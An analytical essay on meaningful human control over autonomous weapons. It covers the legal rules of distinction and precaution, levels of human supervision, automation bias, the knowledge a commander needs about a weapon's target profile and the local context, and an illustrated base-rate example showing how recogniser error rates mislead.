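# Human-machine interaction and meaningful human control over weapons: what users must understand about context and machine limits

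## Autonomous weapons, human control and the forms of interaction

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human action after a person activates it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and some are crude. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, includes mines, guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, systems that protect vehicles against incoming rockets, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something sets them off. None of these has to contain artificial intelligence.

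Many of the weapons that the public calls killer robots are not autonomous under this definition. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a pilot flies the ordinary military drone from a distance and controls every use of its weapons. A missile that steers itself to a target someone has already picked is not autonomous either. Decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides, also fall outside the definition. They still raise some of the same problems, because the person may do little more than agree.

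Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found no definition that everyone accepts. They describe the one above as the standard view, shared by the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. For some years the British Ministry of Defence used a far narrower definition, which reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and so allowed it to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The wording matters because in November 2026 states agreed to UN talks aimed at producing rules by 2028, though they left open whether the rules would be binding (CNA, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

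### From activation to strike

Sensor-fused munitions, which armies already own, illustrate the sequence. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats from the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, uses two as examples, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS-155. Shortly before launch, a commander decides where to place the search area, whose size depends on the model. The munition's sensors scan that area for anything that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The munition homes in on the first match and detonates. After launch, the commander cannot control what it strikes inside the area.

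That stored description is the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The readings may be of heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radar signature. They stand in for what the user wants to hit, but other things can produce them too. Article 36 gave the examples of a tractor, a lorry and a school bus, whose engines might match a profile meant for armoured vehicles.

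A user is anyone who decides on or supervises a weapon's use, including the commander who orders it and the operator who works the system. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, a place and a period, but does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike or exactly when and where it will happen. By contrast, a soldier who aims a guided missile at a particular tank may misjudge the tank but knows which one it is. The user of an autonomous weapon faces this uncertainty even when the weapon works exactly as its makers intended.

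How much this matters depends on time and area. A sensor-fused munition strikes soon after activation. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, noted that with other weapons hours, days, weeks or even months may pass between activation and strike. During that time, the context of use may change. This context includes the place, time, people, objects and opposing forces among which the weapon operates. The user must also account for machine limits, the conditions in which a system errs, degrades or behaves in ways its users cannot foresee. For instance, weather can impair a sensor, and an enemy can feed it false signals.

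### The legal rules an attacker has to apply

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, come up constantly in this debate. Under distinction, attackers may target only military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. They may not target fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

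All three rules depend on circumstances, and a target profile captures few of them. A house may be a military objective while soldiers use it and stop being one when they leave, even though its shape hasn't changed. The ICRC compares two weapons to show how much the choice of target matters. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon whose profile describes the sonar signature and movement of an enemy submarine. But a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC concludes that users must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

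That reading comes from an organisation that wants a treaty, and some lawyers and engineers read the law more permissively. At an expert meeting SIPRI and the ICRC held in Stockholm in June 2019, some participants argued that better technology could in time overcome these difficulties and that users would then need less control during an attack. Others argued that IHL requires human judgement about each context, however good the weapon becomes.

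### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It said that an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" further, and would be entirely legal provided the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. In March 2013, a minister nonetheless assured the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 contrasted the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month. The organisation observed that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing unless the term is defined further. It asked the government to commit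 instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and began to specify what this requires: the people in charge need adequate information, a person must start the attack by a positive act, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 reduced the idea of meaningful human control to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second matters more to the argument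 because it makes control depend on what a person understands as well as on what the person does. Article 36 had already imagined such a case in a 2013 memorandum, in which an operator presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a definition. Diplomats who agreed on little else could therefore all use the term, but this made it less clear. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so listeners could no longer tell whether the speaker meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or over each attack. An operator can have one of these kinds of control without another.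 For example, an operator with a reliable off switch controls the weapon but may not know what it is about to hit.

*Autonomous control is human control*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, also raises a principled objection, which is that people can make broad decisions beforehand and rely on software to carry them out against individual targets. It argues that the legal constraints apply to autonomous targeting as they do to any other capability of a weapon, and that attackers may in some circumstances meet their duties while relying on it. The objection is partly right, since writing a target profile is a human act. But the second premise of Roff and Moyes also applies to acts done in advance, and someone who sets the parameters without being able to foresee their effects is not much better placed than the operator with the light. A person has meaningful human control if they understand enough,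 and can do enough, to be the real author of an attack, though how much is enough remains in dispute.

### Three ways of keeping control

The two camps in Stockholm did agree on practical measures. Boulanin and colleagues sorted these measures into three kinds, all of which armed forces already use.

Designers and users can limit an autonomous weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number and power of its munitions. They can also build in a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down if it goes outside these limits. Limits on the environment keep people and objects that are not targets away from the weapon, for example through an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, or fences and warning signs on land. A third means of control is human-machine interaction, the exchange of information and commands between people and a weapon before, during and after its use. It includes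 live supervision, with the power to veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

The first two reduce the demands on a weapon's user, but they do not generally replace an attentive and well-informed person. If a weapon can strike only incoming missiles, its operator has fewer possible mistakes to think about. Boulanin and colleagues accepted that tight limits might even make live supervision unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, with weapons aimed at objects and not at people.

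To choose these limits well, a person must know what effect they will have in a particular place. A target profile restricted to the heat of large engines protects civilians only if no tractors are working nearby, so the user must know the district and the season as well as the sensor. Half an hour of autonomous operation may be a cautious limit over open sea but a reckless one at a road junction. The effect of barriers depends on how people behave around them. Armies marked and fenced minefields for decades, but civilians kept dying in them, and in 1997 states prohibited anti-personnel mines by treaty. Boulanin and colleagues therefore place one requirement above all three kinds of measure, which is that the user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in the specific environment of use. This takes sufficient understanding of both the weapon and the environment.

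The measures also depend on one another. If an enemy jams the communication link, the user can no longer supervise the weapon in real time, and control then depends entirely on the limits the user set beforehand and on how well the user understood the situation when setting them.

### Five levels of control, and the trouble with "the loop"

Human-machine interaction varies in degree. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machinery. He judged each level in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) and had discussed the subject at greater length in *Staying in the loop* (2016).

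| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
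| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

His reasons come from psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning. When people reason fast, they settle on a coherent story without looking for what is missing. They take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a glance around might show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Slow reasoning can catch the mistake, but it takes attention and time, and stress easily disrupts it. At level 1 the person has to think before anything happens. Even at level 2, people tend to focus on the top entry in a ranked list. At level 3 the program selects the target, and the person needs a reason to reject it. At level 4 the person also has limited time to object, and the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

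Most public discussion uses a simpler picture, in which a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A person in the loop directly controls target selection and the use of force. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, the weapon acts alone. Sharkey's levels 1 to 3 all put a person in the loop, but he calls level 1 ideal and level 3 unacceptable. The label describes a person's place in the process but not what that person knows or has time to consider. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, notes that "in-the-loop" could mean as little as pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon for a mission. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that if people merely rubber-stamp the machine's choices at levels 2 and 3, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

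The picture is also misleading at the other end. A sensor-fused munition belongs at level 5 because nobody vetoes it in flight. But Article 36, a critic of autonomous weapons, reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else is at risk there. Sharkey rejects level 5 outright, without allowing for such cases. His scale also fits badly with the defence of a ship against a salvo of missiles, where human reactions are too slow for the first three levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept the five levels with slight changes, but proposed "if-then" rules that set the level of control the law should require for each use, based on the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task. This seems the better approach, though it needs someone who can describe the place and the weapon correctly.

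### Awareness, bias and trust

Three terms from research on human-machine interaction describe how a user's thinking can go right or wrong at any of these levels.

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a driver sees a ball roll into the street, realises that children are playing behind the parked cars, and brakes before a child appears. A driver who only notices the ball has perception without understanding or foresight. Supervisors of automated systems are prone to lose understanding and foresight because people struggle to stay attentive while watching a machine that runs by itself.

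Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of output, over other available evidence. Drivers show it when they follow the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. An equally ordinary case is a driver who hears no beep from the parking sensor and so reverses into a low post that was plainly visible in the mirror.

The opposite error is to ignore a machine that is right, often because it has raised false alarms before. Calibrated trust avoids both errors by matching reliance on the machine to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. For example, an operator with calibrated trust in a heat-based target profile would rely on it in empty desert but doubt it beside a road used by lorries, whose heat could also match the profile.

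## What a user must know about the place and the machine

An operator can rely on a machine as much as its reliability warrants only by knowing where it works well and what kind of place it is about to work in. Lawyers reach the same requirement by starting from the question of who has to obey the law.

### From the duties of attack to a need for knowledge

Richard Moyes set out much of the argument in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper that Article 36 prepared for diplomats. He begins from the point that the legal duties in an attack fall on people. He quotes the lawyer Marco Sassoli, who told an expert meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law", and notes that the treaty rule on precautions refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A weapon programmed to strike certain heat patterns runs a process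 without applying the rule of distinction, so a commander has to anticipate the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful.

That judgement applies to a particular attack, because whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time. Moyes accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but insists that it have limits in space and time. Without them, a commander could approve a whole campaign on its expected overall result even if individual strikes within it broke the law. He worried that autonomous weapons would lead people to stretch the meaning of "attack" in this way.

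Users can judge an attack in advance only if they can anticipate what it will do. The ICRC wants them to assess every possible strike beforehand, taking into account any change they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike. It adds that this is impossible without strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, because there would be too many possible outcomes. If a weapon's workings are so opaque that its user cannot predict its effects, for instance because machine learning changes how it works after activation, the ICRC considers that the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful in all circumstances.

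To anticipate what a weapon will do, a user must understand the machine, the place, and how the two affect each other. Moyes treats predictability as mainly a property of that interaction. A munition that behaves predictably on a test range may not do so in a farming district. He also argues that, when environments are equally complex, a larger area or a longer period of operation always means less control. This rule cannot be used to compare open sea with a road junction, because they differ in complexity.

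The argument shows that users need knowledge, but not how much. The law requires what is feasible, and Moyes conceded that armed forces already accept some uncertainty about the effects of any weapon. He also wrote that existing law doesn't make clear how much information about the context is enough.

The argument also has an ethical version. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see meaningful human control as a way of complying with existing law from those who see it as an additional requirement. For the second group, a weapon that struck only lawful targets would still be unacceptable if nobody controlled it. One of their reasons is that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, which a person ought to make even if a machine could produce the same answer. People cannot weigh deaths they had no means of expecting. A good record of past strikes might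 therefore reassure a lawyer about the next one, but it wouldn't answer this objection unless the user also understood what the next strike might do.

### What the main lists ask for

Moyes says the user should have accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Information on the outcome sought includes the consequences the commander wants to avoid, and without it nobody can judge whether a foreseen effect is acceptable. He also says the technology should be predictable, unlikely to fail, safe when it does fail, and transparent enough for the people who use it to understand.

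Horowitz and Scharre had proposed something similar a year earlier, after studying what campaigners said and how armed forces use weapons today. They proposed that operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Their last component is proper design, testing and training. This makes people who never see the battlefield partly responsible, because operators can't know a weapon's error rates unless someone has measured them.

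Sharkey's conditions require the most knowledge of the place and none of the machine. The user should have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting an attack, notice and react to any change since the planning stage, take an active mental part, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Most commanders have never had "full" awareness with any weapon. Sharkey doesn't require the user to know how the weapon recognises a target. This is consistent with his rejection of weapons that select their own targets, because a person who picks the target has less need to know what a sensor would have picked. Anyone who accepts some autonomous weapons has to add a requirement that the user understand the machine.

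*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control by the German Bundestag's researchers, puts "information and understanding of the system" first among its five criteria, followed by predictability, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, effective means of intervention, and the attribution of responsibility. The researchers finished the paper on 6 November for a member of parliament who had asked when a person's involvement gives control that is both effective in practice and legally sufficient. The paper does not state the parliament's view.

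In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2022) tried to merge the many lists into one. Kwik collected statements that states, international bodies, campaigners and academics had published between 2013 and 2021, and sorted their demands into five "facets": awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering is a military term for choosing the means to achieve a desired effect on a target, which includes deciding not to use a weapon at all. Context control covers limits on the weapon's tasks, targets, area and time.

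Kwik's main contribution is the order of the elements. Awareness comes first because a commander who lacks it cannot choose the weapon well or tell which limits to put on it. Kwik regards prediction and accountability as results of awareness, weapon choice and limits, not as separate tasks. This is a useful correction to the older lists, because an officer can find out in what weather the manufacturer tested the sensor, but can't do much with an instruction to be predictable.

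Kwik divides awareness into technical awareness (of the system), contextual awareness (of the environment) and interaction awareness (of how the system will react to that environment). His example of the last is an artillery officer who cannot allow for the effect of wind on a mortar shell. The officer may miss even with a thorough knowledge of the mortar and the day's weather report. Interaction awareness also covers what the enemy may do to the weapon. Kwik adds another kind of awareness, which users gain after an attack by finding out what went wrong and using that knowledge in the next decision. He inferred this kind himself, because his sources rarely mention it.

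The framework also addresses the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody will be to blame when an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target. Blame usually requires both a state of mind and a causal link. A programmer may have known about the flaw but is far removed from the attack, while a commander is directly involved but may say that the malfunction was unforeseeable. Kwik replies that the commander's awareness meets the first requirement, and that choosing the weapon and its limits meets the second. This works for a commander who knew the risk and went ahead, but less well for one whose army supplied an opaque machine with little documentation. That commander might be at fault for using a weapon without understanding it, but some of the blame seems to belong to whoever bought it. Kwik leaves the responsibility of designers and buyers largely outside his framework.

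His method can show that people who disagree about autonomous weapons ask for much the same knowledge, but not that commanders can acquire it. He also gave every statement equal weight, so a campaigner's briefing counted as much as a government's position. The sources remain divided on one point, with some insisting on a live link through which a person can intervene and others denying that the law requires one.

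### One inventory

Taken together, the lists yield eight things for a user to know, four about the machine and four about the place.

| Subject | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|
| Target profile | Which sensor readings set off a strike |
| Tested error rates | How often the weapon misses real targets and matches wrong objects, and where the testers measured this |
| Failure conditions | Which weather, light, terrain or interference degrades it, and what it does then |
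| Changes after activation | Whether its software goes on learning, or its behaviour can otherwise shift during the mission |
| Civilians present | Who is in the area, where, and at what hours |
| Lookalike objects | Which civilian things there would fit the profile |
| Expected changes | Who or what may arrive, leave or change status before a strike |
| Deception | How the enemy may hide targets, imitate other objects or feed the sensors false signals |

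The user must also know what the munition does on impact. Moyes contrasts a heavy explosive, which throws blast and fragments over a wide radius, with a projectile that concentrates its force on a small area. But every gunner needs to know this, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

The two halves of the table usually come from different people at different times. Engineers and testers supply the first half, perhaps years before the attack. Intelligence and reconnaissance staff supply the second and update it until shortly before the decision. Kwik observes that armed forces already understand contextual awareness well, because they gather this information before any operation. The difficulty is in combining the two halves. Reconnaissance staff who don't know the target profile cannot list the lookalikes, because they don't know what would resemble a target to the sensor.

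A user must know whether a weapon's software keeps learning after activation, and must decide whether to let it. Learning in the field may help the software adapt better to local conditions, but the test results then describe an earlier version. Kwik suggests that a user may want to switch such learning off for some missions. If a mission requires this and the weapon's design does not allow it, the user should choose another weapon.

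Users must understand how an enemy might deceive the weapon, for legal as well as practical reasons. According to Kwik, the duty of precaution obliges attackers to consider any foreseeable enemy countermeasure that could affect civilians. An enemy who jams a sensor may save a tank, but the munition could then land elsewhere and harm civilians.

### Why an error rate misleads without the context

The second row of the table, on error rates, is the most likely to give users false reassurance. Suppose, for example, that a recogniser detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones as military. The chance that a flagged vehicle is military depends on what share of the passing vehicles are military, but an officer reading those figures might conclude that it is 95%.

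Take 1,000 vehicles in each of two districts. In the first, half the vehicles are military. In the second, 1 in 50 is.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---:|---:|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 980 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 95% | 28% |

The machine is equally good in both places. In the second district civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms among them swamps the correct detections. Statisticians call the underlying proportion of military vehicles the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, then

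share of flagged vehicles that are military = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *d* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.02, this gives 0.019 / 0.068, or about 28%. Test reports don't include the base rate, because it depends on the district and the day.

If vehicles pass in random order and the weapon strikes the first one it flags, it will hit a civilian vehicle about 72% of the time in the second district. With three munitions and independent errors, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is about 98% in the second district and about 14%, or roughly one mission in seven, in the first. Someone who remembered only "95% accurate" might not expect even the 14% risk.

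To make 95% of the flagged vehicles military in the second district, engineers would need to cut the recogniser's false alarms from 1 in 20 civilian vehicles to about 1 in 1,000. The user may be able to improve the results without changing the machine. If a night curfew kept nine-tenths of the civilian vehicles off the road while the military traffic continued, the recogniser would flag 19 military vehicles and about 5 civilian ones, and the share of correct flags would rise from 28% to about 80%. That may still be far too low for a lawful attack, but the user can find the improvement only by knowing both the error rates and the local traffic.

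The calculation also assumes that the test figures hold in the new place, and they may not. If the testers used private cars and the second district is full of lorries, the false-alarm rate might be 10%, and the share of correct flags would fall to about 16%. This is why the inventory includes where testers measured the error rates. Errors are also not always independent. A recogniser that mistakes one refrigerated lorry for a missile launcher will probably mistake the next one too, so the weapon could fire every munition it carries at a convoy of them.

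### Whose knowledge counts

In practice, the figures that one officer holds in the example are spread among engineers, intelligence staff and commanders. A philosophical account of control can help decide who has to know what. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons, so that they would have acted differently given a strong reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from minds to systems made of people and machines, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

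The first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory to self-driving cars, describes this as covariation, meaning that the system's behaviour should change when the reasons change. Tracking doesn't require a person to steer the machine from moment to moment. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles and spare farmers has a reason to hold fire when a tractor appears, but a munition that responds only to engine heat doesn't track that reason.

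The condition leaves open whose reasons the machine should track. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors who use diagnostic software, argues that someone must therefore first decide which norms and values the system should follow. For weapons, this is partly a legal question, but a commander, a government and the people living in the target area may still want different things from the same machine.

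The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call "a proper moral understanding". That person must appreciate what the system can do and that they are answerable for the consequences, so being named on an order isn't enough. The two philosophers therefore want military commanders to have a sound understanding of the function, capabilities and limitations of the weapons available to them.

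However, an engineer who understands the weapon perfectly but has never heard of the district where it will operate can meet the condition as literally worded. The commander may know the district but nothing about the weapon. Together they have all the required knowledge, yet neither could have foreseen the strike on the refrigerated lorry. Moyes accepts that different people and systems may supply the information, but says that understanding of the outcome sought, the technology and the context has to "coalesce" at some point where a person can make an informed judgement. For an autonomous weapon, that point has to come before activation at the latest, because the user may have no further choice afterwards. Tracing then requires at least one person who can apply knowledge of the machine to the place and who has the authority to refuse.

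The user does not have to do the engineering or the reconnaissance personally. A commander can rely on a specialist's finding that the recogniser confuses two kinds of lorry, just as commanders rely on lawyers and weather forecasters. But the commander has to know enough to ask for the finding, and needs to receive it in a form that affects the decision.

### How deep understanding has to go

People who accept the whole list still disagree about how well a user must understand the machine's inner workings. Some call for functional understanding, which means knowing what the weapon does, how often it errs and when its performance degrades. Others call for an explanation of why it produces a particular result.

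The demand for explanation is as old as the phrase "meaningful human control". The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* quotes a 2013 report in which Article 36 called for operators to have "information on why any specific object has been suggested as a target". Liu and Xu (2025), writing about artificial intelligence in general in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how a system makes its decisions. The United States, by contrast, told other governments in 2017 that the person deploying a weapon should know its performance from extensive testing and operational experience. This standard requires functional understanding, which a person could have even of an opaque machine.

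Those who think functional understanding is enough can point out that soldiers use many devices they cannot explain. Few radio operators could describe the mathematics of their encryption. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and processors, and a computer then guides the missile. They hold that the pilot still has meaningful human control, and that any usable definition has to account for such cases. A standard that required users to explain the inner workings would rule out much equipment that nobody objects to.

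Machine-learning systems can fail less predictably than conventional weapons. A shell drifts a little further in a slightly stronger wind, so a gunner can use a few test firings to estimate roughly how far it will drift at wind speeds in between. An image-recognition system trained by machine learning may classify one image correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same to a person, because it relies on a feature that nobody noticed. Kwik retells a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly from enemy tanks with high accuracy but had learned to distinguish cloudy skies from sunny ones. More tests with photographs from the same days would not have revealed the problem.

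Even if the story is a legend, the problem it illustrates is real. An error rate summarises test results, and it predicts performance only where the new conditions resemble the test conditions in the respects that affect the machine. A mortar gunner can work out those respects from physics, but the user of a learned recogniser may have no idea what they are. The pilot's case is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks, because long experience and well-understood engineering have established the conditions in which a radar reading can be trusted.

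Engineers can find such limits by explaining a recogniser's inner workings, by testing it across many kinds of terrain, season and traffic, or by searching deliberately for inputs that fool it. The user needs a practical account of where the test results stop applying. A commander who has this does not need a theory of neural networks. Without it, plausible explanations for single targets might leave the commander no better off, and whether such explanations improve operators' judgement at all has to be tested experimentally.

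Some machines will remain opaque even to their makers, and lawyers disagree about whether commanders can lawfully use them. In an earlier article with Tom van Engers, Kwik argued that no lawful use is possible if a lack of transparency leaves the commander with too little technical awareness. Van den Boogaard and Roorda, whom he quotes, say that poor understanding of a system's effects "may be fully compensated by a full capacity to decide on its use". Roorda had earlier observed that a commander who doesn't understand a weapon will be inclined to restrict it, and from this Kwik concludes in his later article that much tighter limits can make up for deficient awareness. In a published report, one of the journal's reviewers praised the later article but thought Kwik possibly underestimated the "black box" aspect of artificial intelligence.

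A commander who does not understand a weapon can compensate by not using it. Tighter limits on its use compensate only if they work regardless of which errors the machine makes. If no civilians or civilian objects are within the weapon's reach, its errors cannot harm any, and the commander need not know what those errors are. A ten-minute limit reduces the number of things that can change, but if the recogniser mistakes a common type of van for a rocket launcher, the weapon could still attack a van that is already parked there. To rely on such a limit, the commander has to know which errors it prevents, and a commander who does not understand the weapon lacks that knowledge.

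### Whether good scores elsewhere can make up for ignorance

The same issue arises in arithmetic form when people try to measure control. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, proposed a score for cyber weapons that select their own targets. They rate a state from 0 to 1 on how well it understands the system, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to do so, and can audit it afterwards. They then add the ratings with fixed weights:

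score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit.

Override has the largest weight because European law on artificial intelligence and ICRC guidance both stress the ability to stop a system. The weights, which Nayak and colleagues call illustrative, do not come from data or a panel of experts. The researchers scored eleven operations that governments or security firms have attributed to states. Volt Typhoon, a long-running Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, scored highest at 0.66. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, scored 0.44.

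Because the ratings are added together, high ratings can make up for a low one. A state that scored 0 for understanding and 1 for everything else would total 0.75, more than any of the eleven real cases. Under the scoring rules, 0 for understanding means that nobody documented how the system behaves before releasing it. Such a state could still have a complete list of targets, a permanent stop button, hours in which to press it and excellent records.

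Nayak and colleagues also calculate a pass mark, which rises with the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. At a probability of 85% the pass mark is 0.875, and the state that understands nothing fails. At 60% the pass mark is 0.70, and the same state passes. Nayak and colleagues recognise that a high total can hide a weak component. In their own example, a system with an inadequate override score of 0.60 and full marks elsewhere scores 0.88 overall, just above the pass mark of 0.875. They therefore require a check of each component as well as the total. With that check, understanding would have to reach at least 0.60 when the probability is 60%, and the state would fail, as it should.

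The check fixes the test but makes the total score redundant for deciding whether a system passes, because any system that meets the minimum on every component also reaches the pass mark. The total may still be useful for ranking systems, though the rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves. When the team had three separate instances of a language model score the same cases, the three agreed closely, but the highest score they gave any real operation was 0.37.

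Adding the ratings also misrepresents how the components relate. An override is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the system fails, because they can't tell when to use it. Taking the lowest rating, or multiplying the ratings, might be better because a zero for understanding would then give a zero overall. But either method would let low ratings on some other components reduce the overall score too much. For example, a weapon that keeps no records is hard to investigate after an attack, but its user may have understood the attack well. The case for a fixed minimum is stronger for understanding and prediction, because a person who lacks both has no basis for judging whether the attack should begin.

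## Whether control has to be exercised at the time of attack

A commander who understands both the weapon and the place at launch may be wrong about the place an hour later. Some scholars hold that a person must therefore judge each attack close to the time force is used, while others think that engineers, planners and commanders can do most of the judging beforehand.

One case shows the differences. A commander expects enemy armoured vehicles on a country road and releases a loitering munition above it for two hours. The munition is set to strike large vehicles with hot engines. At launch, reconnaissance has found no civilians in the area, but seventy minutes later a bus full of villagers turns onto the road. Its engine may match the target profile, or it may be driving beside an armoured vehicle when the munition strikes.

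### Judgement at the point of use

In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina argues that the judgements IHL demands require someone to interpret a particular situation, and that numbers or technical indicators cannot settle them. People who write software or buy weapons do not have that situation in front of them, so she concludes that their earlier input cannot substitute for the user's control at the point of use, including during a specific attack. She adds that designers may have to limit a weapon to human speed so that the user can exercise this control.

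The ICRC's position paper places the legal assessment at activation rather than at the moment of the strike. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody chooses a target afterwards. It compares this to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays one. The ICRC therefore accepts a judgement made two hours ahead, but only under limits that keep the judgement valid. Users may attack only those types of target whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. This almost rules out people, who may surrender or be wounded, and objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC also wants a treaty to keep these weapons away from civilians and to require supervision and a way to switch them off.

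On the country road, the commander would have to know at launch who might come along in the next two hours. Suppose buses pass at random, once every six hours on average. The chance of at least one appearing is about 28% over two hours and about 3% over ten minutes. If the commander could have learned of the bus service, and the munition can't tell a bus from an armoured carrier, the two-hour launch is wrong even if no bus comes. The fact that armoured vehicles are military by nature doesn't protect the bus, because the sensor responds to heat and size. If nobody could have foreseen the bus, the commander has done what the ICRC asks at launch, and the villagers' safety then depends on a supervisor noticing them.

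Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an assessment made when the weapon is activated comes too early. The treaty duty to verify targets concerns "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the actual object that the weapon is about to hit. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object the sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari supports his reading with the drafting history and court decisions. When an international tribunal tried a commander over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, for example, the judges asked whether any credible intelligence supported treating the specific target as military, and found none.

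He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and identifying the specific object. People can do some of this before launch, but they can't finish it until the weapon has found an object. They also have to wait to judge proportionality, since it applies only to attacks on military objectives.

At launch, the commander could not verify a bus that wasn't there. This creates a difficulty for the ICRC, which also insists that only people may make legal assessments. If both points are right, a person has to check each object after the munition finds it, and the munition is no longer autonomous. Otherwise a machine has to do part of the verification, and Sari examines how people and machines might divide it. The ICRC avoids the difficulty by inferring the time of the assessment partly from how the weapon works. That inference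 is weak, because if a weapon leaves no time to perform a legal duty, the right conclusion may be that nobody should use it. A defender could reply that the duty covers only what is feasible and that nothing more is feasible after launch, but that excuse is weak when the attacker chose a weapon that prevents checking.

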